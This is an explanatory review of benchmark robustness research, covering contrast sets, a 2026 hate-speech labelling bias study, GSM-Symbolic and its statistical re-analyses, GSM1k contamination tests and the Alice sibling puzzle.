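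For each test, Gardner and colleagues chose one of the best models available in 2020. The table gives the models' scores on seven of the ten tests, in percent. The "whole sets" column gives robust accuracy. The last two columns show how people did on four of the tests.

| Test | Model, originals | Model, edits | Model, whole sets | People, originals | People, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
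| For or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Cause and effect (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Order of events (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| Sentences about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| Counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |

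The models did worse on the edited versions in every case, by 5 to 26 percentage points, and scores fell further when a model had to get every version in a set right. Much of this further drop arises simply because several answers are less likely to all be right than one. The film-review model got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs, close to the 79.0% expected if its errors on the two versions were unrelated. Most NLVR2 sets have three versions, and the model got 30.1% of sets entirely right, close to the roughly 28% expected for three unrelated answers at its accuracies.

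The film-review score is also about as low as it could be given those two accuracies. The model almost never got both versions of a review wrong, although this would have happened in about five of the 488 pairs if the errors were unrelated. This may be because a reversed review keeps much of its original wording. If that wording sounds negative, the model is more likely to get the negative version right and the positive version wrong.

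The parser shows the same tendency much more strongly, which is why its relative consistency was close to zero in Johnson and Marasović's reanalysis. It linked 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones correctly, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. It got exactly one right in about three-quarters of pairs, and the correlation within pairs was about −0.52. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to a preference for certain word combinations. For "demanded talks with", the parser would favour linking the phrase to either "demanded" or "talks" and mostly ignore what came after "with". An ordinary test might never reveal this, because any particular three-word combination is rare.

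DROP had the largest fall. Some of its edits deliberately added a step of reasoning, which should make a question harder for anyone, but when Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edits by type, the model did best on those questions. It scored 67.5 on them, 53.2 when an edit reversed part of the question's meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when an edit changed the order of events. These scores give partial credit for overlapping words. The original test had offered a shortcut on questions about the order of events, where the model scored lowest, although only 25 of the 100 edits were of that kind.

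A contrast set can show that a model fails on slightly changed versions of a question, but a model that passes may still fail on other similar changes. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, and point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

### How people did on the edits

People's scores help show whether the edited questions are harder or contain more mistakes than the originals, because either problem should lower those scores too. On the film reviews, people's accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%, while the model's fell by almost 10 points. People lost 1.2 points on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, where the models lost 4.6 and 15.2.

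The results for Quoref are less clear. People's scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, nearly half as much as the model's, so some of the model's loss may come from harder questions or faulty edits. Gardner and colleagues tested people on at least 100 original questions and one edited version of each. If each Quoref score came from 100 answers marked right or wrong, the 6.8-point drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 14 points.

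The people tested were the paper's authors. None of them answered questions they had edited, but they knew what the edits were for and were experienced with this sort of material. The other six tests, including DROP, have no human check. The researchers also did not report how often a person got every version in a set right, so there is no human score to compare with the model's 29.9% on whole Quoref sets.

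CondaQA, a test from 2022, contains questions about passages with a negation. Each question comes with the original passage and three edited versions, one that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to and one that removes it. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) report human scores of 91.9% on the original passages and 81.6% on complete sets of four passages. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 72.4% and 45.9%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, scored 78.8% and 48.5%.

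The models lost nearly three times as many points as people did, but they also had lower accuracy to begin with. If accuracy were the same on every version and errors were unrelated, people would complete about 71% of sets, o3-mini 27% and Llama 39%, and all three did better than that. The models' larger losses alone therefore don't show that their answers are less consistent than a person's would be at the same accuracy.

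### Larger models in 2023

Three years after the first contrast sets, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked whether larger models had solved the problems that such tests exposed. They trained 19 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on standard datasets and tested them on data from other sources and on questions designed to be difficult. Film reviews had become easy for the best models, which scored 95.7% on the experts' edited reviews, up from 84.2% in 2020, and 94.5% on the crowd workers' edits. On edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions typed into Google, the best score was 79.3%, up from 71.1% in 2020 but still about 10 points below the same model's score on the ordinary test.

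They then measured the robust accuracy of Flan-T5-11B, a 2022 model, on CondaQA and on all the text-only contrast sets except the grammar test. On IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO (a test of common sense about time), it got every question right in many more sets than the 2020 models had. But its robust accuracy remained low on every test except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, accuracy improved more on single questions than on whole sets.

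Prompting the model to reason in steps before answering did not raise robust accuracy on any test. Sampling several chains of reasoning and combining their answers raised it on only two. Flan-T5's training data also included training questions from all of these tests except CondaQA, which may account for part of its improvement over the 2020 models. The study compares models from 2020 with models from 2022 and 2023, and later systems may do much better on the same sets.

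Gupta and colleagues also found evidence that many automatic edits change the correct answer. They examined five programs that change words or letters in a text until a classifier gives a different answer. The usual way of scoring these programs assumes that the correct answer stays the same. According to GPT-4's labels, three of the programs had changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases on a test similar to SNLI. Those labels are imperfect, and matched a human's on only 80% to 84% of the altered examples in a check of two programs. Even so, many of the apparent failures were probably correct responses to a question whose answer had changed.

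### Edits written by language models

Because experts' time is expensive, some researchers have used language models to write the edits. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to make small changes that would make a text harder to classify without changing its correct label. They call the results contrast sets, although most of the edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets do change the correct answer.

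DistilBERT, a small classifier, was more accurate on film reviews edited by GPT-4o (95.4%) than on the originals (93.35%). GPT-4o-mini's edits also raised accuracy slightly, to 94.0%, while those of the older GPT-3.5 lowered it to 88.8%. On SNLI, the edits of all seven models lowered accuracy, from 86.25% to between 48.6% and 80.6%. But no person checked whether the original labels still applied, so some of the apparent failures on SNLI may come from edits that changed the correct answer by mistake.

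Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran DistilBERT on the reviews whose sentiment experts had reversed. It classified 96.3% of the originals and 84.8% of the reversals correctly. It got both right in 81.6% of pairs, almost exactly the 81.7% expected if the errors were unrelated. With GPT-4o's edits, which preserved the answer, it got both versions right in 93.2% of pairs, compared with the 89.1% expected from unrelated errors. Reviews that DistilBERT misclassified were usually misclassified again after an answer-preserving edit, but errors did not carry over in this way when the sentiment was reversed.

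Gill and colleagues tried the harder task of having a model, GPT-4 Turbo, write both questions and answer-changing edits. They refined their instructions for CondaQA and DROP over several rounds, and one of them checked the results by hand. About 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the rules for writing them. The model was good at rewording or removing a negation but poor at adding a reasoning step to a DROP question.

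Sixteen language researchers then compared the model's work with the human originals and often preferred the model's. For instance, they judged 77% of its rewordings of a negation valid, compared with 65% of those from the published CondaQA. An edit was valid if it followed the written guidelines. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's simpler edits follow the guidelines more closely, while people interpret them more freely.

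Simpler edits also made the test easier. Gill and colleagues kept only items that one of them had judged valid and whose answer at least two of three people agreed on. On DROP, each set contained a question and a version with an extra step. Robust accuracy was higher on the model-written sets for all five models tested, rising from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o, from 60% to 76% for o3-mini and from 28% to 30% for Llama-3.3-70B. The base questions were easier too, so the edits account for only part of the difference.

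On CondaQA, three models completed more of the generated sets than of the human-written ones, but Llama completed far fewer (36.4%, against 51.2%). The percentages match samples of only 43 and 44 sets, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Llama ranked first on the human-written sets and last on the generated ones, so a benchmark made this way can mislead even someone who only wants to know which model is best.

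### The hate-speech study of September 2026

Researchers and online platforms now use language models to label text, and usually check the models by measuring how well they agree with human labels. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether a model that agrees well with human labels overall also applies the same standard to different groups of people. On 24 and 25 September 2026, they ran four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

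The main material was HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 short English texts labelled hateful or non-hateful. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on hateful and non-hateful texts, so a model cannot score well by favouring the more common label.

Wang and Song also used 2,438 pairs of film reviews, each made up of an original and a version that Kaushik's crowd workers had edited to reverse its sentiment. DeepSeek got 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited reviews right. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, its robust accuracy, the share of pairs with both reviews right, would be the product of those two figures, 0.879. The observed figure was 0.877. For every model and type of pair they examined, in both collections, robust accuracy was within 0.008 of this independence baseline.

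With those two accuracies, DeepSeek's robust accuracy could have been as high as 92.0%, so it did not have to match the baseline. Despite this match, base accuracy is not a sufficient summary, since DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 95.5% on originals to 87.7% on pairs. More than half of that drop would have occurred even if the edited reviews had been no harder than the originals.

The edited reviews were harder mainly when the edit turned a negative review positive. The models classified 78% to 90% of these correctly, compared with 94% to 98% of all other reviews. All four models misclassified the same 170 texts, and 83 of these were negative reviews made positive. The models' explanations mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of these edits may not have fully reversed the review, in which case the models' answers were reasonable.

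For hate speech, Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each already filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group changes within a template, and the correct label stays the same. The sentences are hateful in 325 of the templates.

They measured how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about one group than about the other six. For women, they scored each hateful template 1 if the model missed the sentence about women and 0 if not, then subtracted the average score for the other six groups. If a model missed the sentence about women and one of the other six, the excess would be 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Averaged over all hateful templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2), 4.4 for DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6), 1.6 for GLM (0.4 to 3.1)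 and 0.6 for MiniMax, whose interval included zero. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%, which implies an average of about 1.5% for the other groups.

Random variation in the answers would not explain this, because it should affect all seven groups alike. HateCheck had already reported the same pattern in 2021 in older classifiers, which made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

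The models' explanations suggest why they classified the sentences differently. When the speaker "can't stand" women like the person addressed, Hy4's explanation described personal dislike of an individual. When the same sentence was about trans people, the explanation described aversion to a group and therefore hate speech. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 failed to flag the sentence about women but flagged it for other groups, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. They identified the contrast by searching the explanations for set phrases, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

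Changing the group may also change the meaning. "Woman" is an everyday way to refer to a person, so an insult to "that woman" may be aimed only at her, while a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a minority identity. If so, some of the models' distinctions would be defensible and HateCheck's labels too strict. This argument is weaker for one of the sentences Hy4 missed, which called women in general sickening.

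Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but excess misses for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, but the interval for DeepSeek's change ran from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so a substantial improvement remains possible. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases, Hy4 stopped flagging a sentence because immigrants were not on the list.

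Matching the sentences also reduced an apparent bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on the texts about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The excess error rate for texts about Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points within identical templates, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

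The pair score added almost nothing on film reviews, while the swapped groups revealed a clear difference, because the two analyses use matching for different purposes. On the reviews, errors within a pair were largely independent, so robust accuracy added little information to the two separate accuracies. The group analysis compares accuracy on sentences about women with accuracy on the same sentences about other people, and would find the gap even if errors within each template were unrelated. Matching the sentences rules out the surrounding wording as the cause of the gap.

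The gap has little effect on balanced accuracy because that measure averages over the groups. Women are the target in one of every seven hateful template sentences, so a miss rate 8.3 points higher for women lowers accuracy on all hateful template sentences by about 1.2 points. Hateful texts make up half of the balanced accuracy score, so the score falls by about 0.6 points.

Shared errors can also have little effect on the pair score when accuracy is high. HateCheck includes pairs in which the second text disguises the first with altered spelling. Hy4's errors on HateCheck's answer-preserving pairs had a correlation of 0.55, since it tended to miss a hateful sentence about women in both spellings, but its robust accuracy was only 0.7 points above the independence baseline. If Hy4 was equally accurate on both versions, these figures imply an accuracy of about 98.7%. At that accuracy, even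 errors that always occurred together would have raised the pair score only 1.3 points above the baseline.

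## School arithmetic with new names and numbers

HateCheck's templates kept a sentence fixed and changed the group it described. The technique suits arithmetic even better, because a program can put new numbers into a word problem and calculate the new answer. In October 2024, researchers at Apple did this with GSM8K, the set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, which require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

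Anyone can download these questions with their answers, so they may be in the text that later models were trained on. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how well high GSM8K scores hold up when details of the questions change. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates by marking the names and numbers as variables, giving each number a range, and adding conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants. The researchers checked ten samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

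In one original question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. In the template, each of the three counts can range from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500, and the answer from 85 to 200. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 238 − (71 + 47 + 30) = 90.

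### The results of 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in its instructions. The table shows the accuracy of eight of these models in percent. The figures after the first column are averages over variants scored separately, so none of them is a robust accuracy.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
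|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

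With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original questions, and the median drop was 5.9 points. The two most extreme results, a 24.4-point drop for Gemma-7b and a 13.6-point rise for Llama3-8b, are probably clerical errors. Each model's published score and standard deviation on the changed questions are identical to those of its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions scored very differently on the originals. When other researchers reran the test in 2026, Gemma-7b dropped by 0.3 points and Llama3-8b by 7.6.

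Changing only the names left average scores close to the original ones. Changing the numbers lowered them further, and changing both lowered them most. The larger drop with new numbers could mean that models had memorised answers, which would be wrong only when the numbers changed, or that the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of variants, with Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets about 15 points apart. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, that chance alone would produce such a spread. If a model has an 82% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such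 scores typically lie about 17 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time, whatever the names, so an ideal reasoner's score would not vary. That definition of an ideal reasoner is reasonable, but it allows for no slips in arithmetic.

The columns with added clauses cover longer versions of the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18. Most models did much worse on these longer questions, but o1-preview did not.

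Arithmetic errors explain only part of that fall. The researchers found that 97.1% of the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote for the questions with two added clauses were correct. If a solution took eight equations and errors were independent, all eight would be right 79% of the time. The model solved only 41.8% of the questions, so it must often have set up the wrong calculation. Longer problems are harder for anyone to set up, though, and the paper reports no human scores for comparison.

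The last column comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with an added clause that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was 67 points lower than on the original questions, and even o1-preview's was almost 19 points lower. Most of the stronger models did not improve when shown eight solved variants of the same question without the extra clause, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

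Based on these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 tests

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the fall on new names and numbers was more than chance by comparing the 50 variant scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average of the 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a fall of 5.9 points looks very large. But the original score of 88% is based on only 100 answers and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The fall is less than twice that, so it could be chance.

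The critics at ICLR Blogposts compared the two scores with a test that allows for error in both. They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of those four were Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, whose published scores look like copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since conceded that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they do not accept those assumptions.

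The critics had only each model's overall scores, so they had to treat every answer as independent. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, recorded the result for every question, and found that answers to variants of the same question were far from independent. Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model they tested, had an average accuracy of 87.6% on the variants. If its chance of success had been the same on every question, it would almost never have got the same result on an original and all 50 of its variants, but it did so for 56 of the 100 questions. A model usually gets the toy problem right with most numbers or wrong with most numbers, so testing it on more variants of that problem adds little information.

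The same count also limits the possible range of robust accuracy. Gemma-2-27b-it got 90 originals right, so it got at most 10 of the 56 uniform questions wrong in every version. It therefore solved between 46% and 56% of the questions in all 51 versions. For Phi-3.5-mini, with a base accuracy of 87%, the range is 20% to 33%. Much of the gap between each model's base and robust accuracy comes from requiring 51 right answers instead of one.

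Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for observations that come in groups. It describes each answer like this:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a variant

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the second term applies only to variants. The baseline, called a random intercept, can differ between templates because some questions are harder than others. The method then tests whether variants do worse than the original from the same template. Templates varied widely in difficulty. For Phi-3.5-mini, a question one standard deviation easier than average had about 18 times the odds of a right answer that an average question had.

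To see how much the result depended on the choice of questions, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from their 100, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model, keeping each template's original and variants together. They did not count the effect of being a variant as significant if it changed sign in a sizeable share of the repetitions.

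Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance alone. After correcting for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This method is not always stricter than the earlier ones. Llama3-8b's drop from 55.0% to 47.4% would not be significant if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, but it is significant, before the correction, when each variant is compared with its own original. The test is limited by having only one original per template, so even 500 variants per template would barely improve it.

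A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 lost 6.7 points, with an interval running from a severe fall to a very slight rise. The agreement among 19 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain easier numbers than the variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

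### Larger numbers

The original problems did contain smaller numbers. ICLR Blogposts had already noted that the template for the toy problem could not reproduce the original, because the original's total of 62 and answer of 14 lie outside the permitted ranges. The critics measured how well two models could add numbers of different lengths and estimated how often each would get all three of the problem's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is equal to most of the model's published fall in accuracy, but for Llama3-8b-instruct the difference was only 0.8 points.

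One template might be unusual, so Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits from all the questions. The numbers in the variants were clearly larger. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues widened some number ranges slightly to get enough variants, but wrote that the range did not increase significantly and argued that models could handle numbers of that size. Their own check partly supports this. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a solution with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the published fall was 7.9 points.

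Długosz and colleagues added a third term to the equation to account for number size. The term scores each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so the score rises by 1 when one of the numbers becomes ten times larger. The toy problem scores 5.1 with its original numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.4 with 71, 47, 30 and 238. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra point multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so this change in numbers alone would roughly halve the odds.

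The table lists the eight models whose accuracy fell significantly. An odds ratio of 0.33 means that the odds of a right answer on a variant are a third of those on the original question, so a 90% chance of success would fall to about 75%. The last column gives the same ratio after adjusting for the size of the numbers.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Allowing for number size |
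|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

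Długosz and colleagues conclude that large numbers account for statistical significance in half of the cases. This is true, but the ratios suggest a smaller role. Adjusting for large numbers removes around half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral. It removes about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, which was enough to make two borderline results non-significant. It changes almost nothing for gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama3-8b.

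### Other prompt formats

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions but presented the eight worked examples in four other ways. One version reworded the solutions, and another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In the other two, the examples were short Python programs, so the model had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic.

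The fall in accuracy was not significant in any of the four formats for five of the eight models: gemma-2-9b, Mathstral, Llama3-8b, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. It remained significant for phi-2 in both ordinary-language formats, and for gemma-2b with the reworded solutions, where accuracy fell from 21.0% on the originals to 10.9% on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini showed a barely significant fall in one of the program formats (p = 0.0495). The effect of large numbers was not significant for any model once Python did the arithmetic.

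The results for phi-2 are the most informative. It solved 39.7% of the variants when it did its own arithmetic in the standard format. When it wrote programs instead, it solved 66.6% of the variants and 63.0% of the originals. A model that could only recite old solutions could not have written working programs for two-thirds of the new questions. Arithmetic doesn't account for all of the improvement, because phi-2 left many questions blank in the standard format but not in the others. Blank answers don't fully explain its lower scores on the variants either, because it still lost 17 points on them when the examples had headings.

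The loss of significance means much less for Llama3-8b. Its accuracy on the originals fell from 55.0% to 21.0% with reworded solutions and 16.0% with headings, and many of its answers were empty. It handled these formats so poorly that it had little accuracy left to lose on the variants.

Długosz and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, because the drops occurred only in the standard format and number size didn't explain them. They acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same result. Neither drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so both may be due to chance.

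The re-evaluation left out the original study's four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality, and Phi-3-small because of a technical problem. It did not test the questions with added clauses or the irrelevant clause, and it included no models released after the original study.

### Memorised originals or harder variants

To separate memory from difficulty, a tester needs new questions that are no harder than the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new questions in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps to GSM8K, then discarded candidates until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which removes most of the problem with large numbers.

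Human annotators could barely tell the new questions from GSM8K questions. Given four GSM8K questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones in the same time, so the new questions were, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still did worse on them, by up to 8 points. Scores fell for almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models, and half of the eight models in the table above belong to those two families. The leading models of 2024, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

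To test for memorization more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test questions word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on the new questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This is good evidence that some test questions had leaked into training data. However, the correlation leaves most of the variation between models unexplained, and a model might assign a high probability to the wording of GSM8K after training on many similar questions but not the test questions themselves.

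Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points on GSM1k. On the GSM-Symbolic variants it fell by 11.6 points in the 2024 study and 20.3 in the re-evaluation. If memorization accounts for about 6 points of each drop, something else about the variants accounts for the other 6 to 14 or so, and the results with Python suggest that this was mostly arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the three tests used different questions and settings, but it is consistent with Phi-2 having seen some of the original questions and also being bad at arithmetic. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the GSM1k questions, none of which it could have seen.

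A model that has memorized particular answers should get those original questions right and nearly all of their variants wrong. Długosz and colleagues counted the templates on which a model's accuracy differed by more than 80 points between the original and the variants, in either direction. They found 9 out of 100 for phi-2, 4 for Phi-3.5-mini and 3 for Gemma-2-27b-it. Some of these differences will come from lucky or unlucky answers to the single original, so outright recall can have affected only a few questions per model. Memory could still have helped by making it easier to set up the calculation for a familiar question. A tester could also check how often a wrong answer to a variant is the correct answer to the original, as Jiang and colleagues did with redrawn charts.

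The strongest models of 2024 show little drop for either explanation to account for. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a capable enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. They point to Mistral Large, the only model in its family whose score did not fall, because the company is unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone.

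### The irrelevant clause in 2026

In the 2024 results, only the irrelevant clause sharply lowered every model's accuracy, and the critics at ICLR Blogposts confirmed that the drop was significant for all 25 models. Unlike unrelated text placed before a question, the clause concerns the things the model has to count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test in March with the version of GPT-4o current when the original paper appeared and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 ordinary variants, following the three examples in the original paper. Removing malformed questions left 945, and accuracy on these fell almost exactly as it had in 2024.

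GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. One accepted clause offered a discount for buying 50 or more anchors when the question involved fewer. A rejected one stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would reasonably change his score. On the 117 accepted questions, adding the clause lowered each of the three models' accuracy by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

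Progress since 2024 can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o itself no longer showed a large fall. The difference comes from the added clauses. If someone mentions that five kiwis were small, a reader may reasonably wonder whether those five still count. The same objection applies to one of the failures printed in the original paper, where the question was how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The model's answer was marked wrong because it left out the donated ones. In another example, o1-preview made a clear mistake. Asked what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, it took 10% off today's prices.

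The filtering may also have made the test too easy. A language model judged which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have rejected the very ones that language models tend to act on, whether or not a careful person would. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the test could miss a real fall of about 4 points. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted more of them (36%), and the falls on that larger set were still not significant. But the two models agreed only weakly about which clauses were irrelevant. Giving the same questions to people, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k, would show how often people also act on these clauses, for example by subtracting the small kiwis.

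## Simple puzzles with one number or one condition changed

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's 6 sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is 7. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, the answer is M + 1 whatever N is, as long as all the siblings have the same parents.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, call this the Alice in Wonderland problem. They made it public in May 2024, and the January 2026 version of their paper includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method resembles the GSM8K templates, but no number in the Alice problem exceeds 7, so difficult arithmetic can't explain a wrong answer. The four main versions are:

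| Version | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers tested each model on every version at least 30 times under each of several sets of instructions, one of which told the model to think carefully and check its work. GPT-4 got version 4 right almost every time and version 3 almost never. A benchmark that included only one of these versions would have given GPT-4 a score near 100% or near 0%, depending on which it included.

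Chance can't explain a difference this large. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times per set of instructions, so the standard error of each success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points. The repeated answers also serve as a control, because they show how much results vary when the puzzle stays the same. On versions 3 and 4, the result rarely changed between attempts.

GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four versions, but its robust accuracy over the set would be close to zero because it almost always failed version 3. Among the conventional models in the main comparison, only GPT-4o (59%) and Claude 3 Opus (51%) averaged higher. Many models never gave a right answer.

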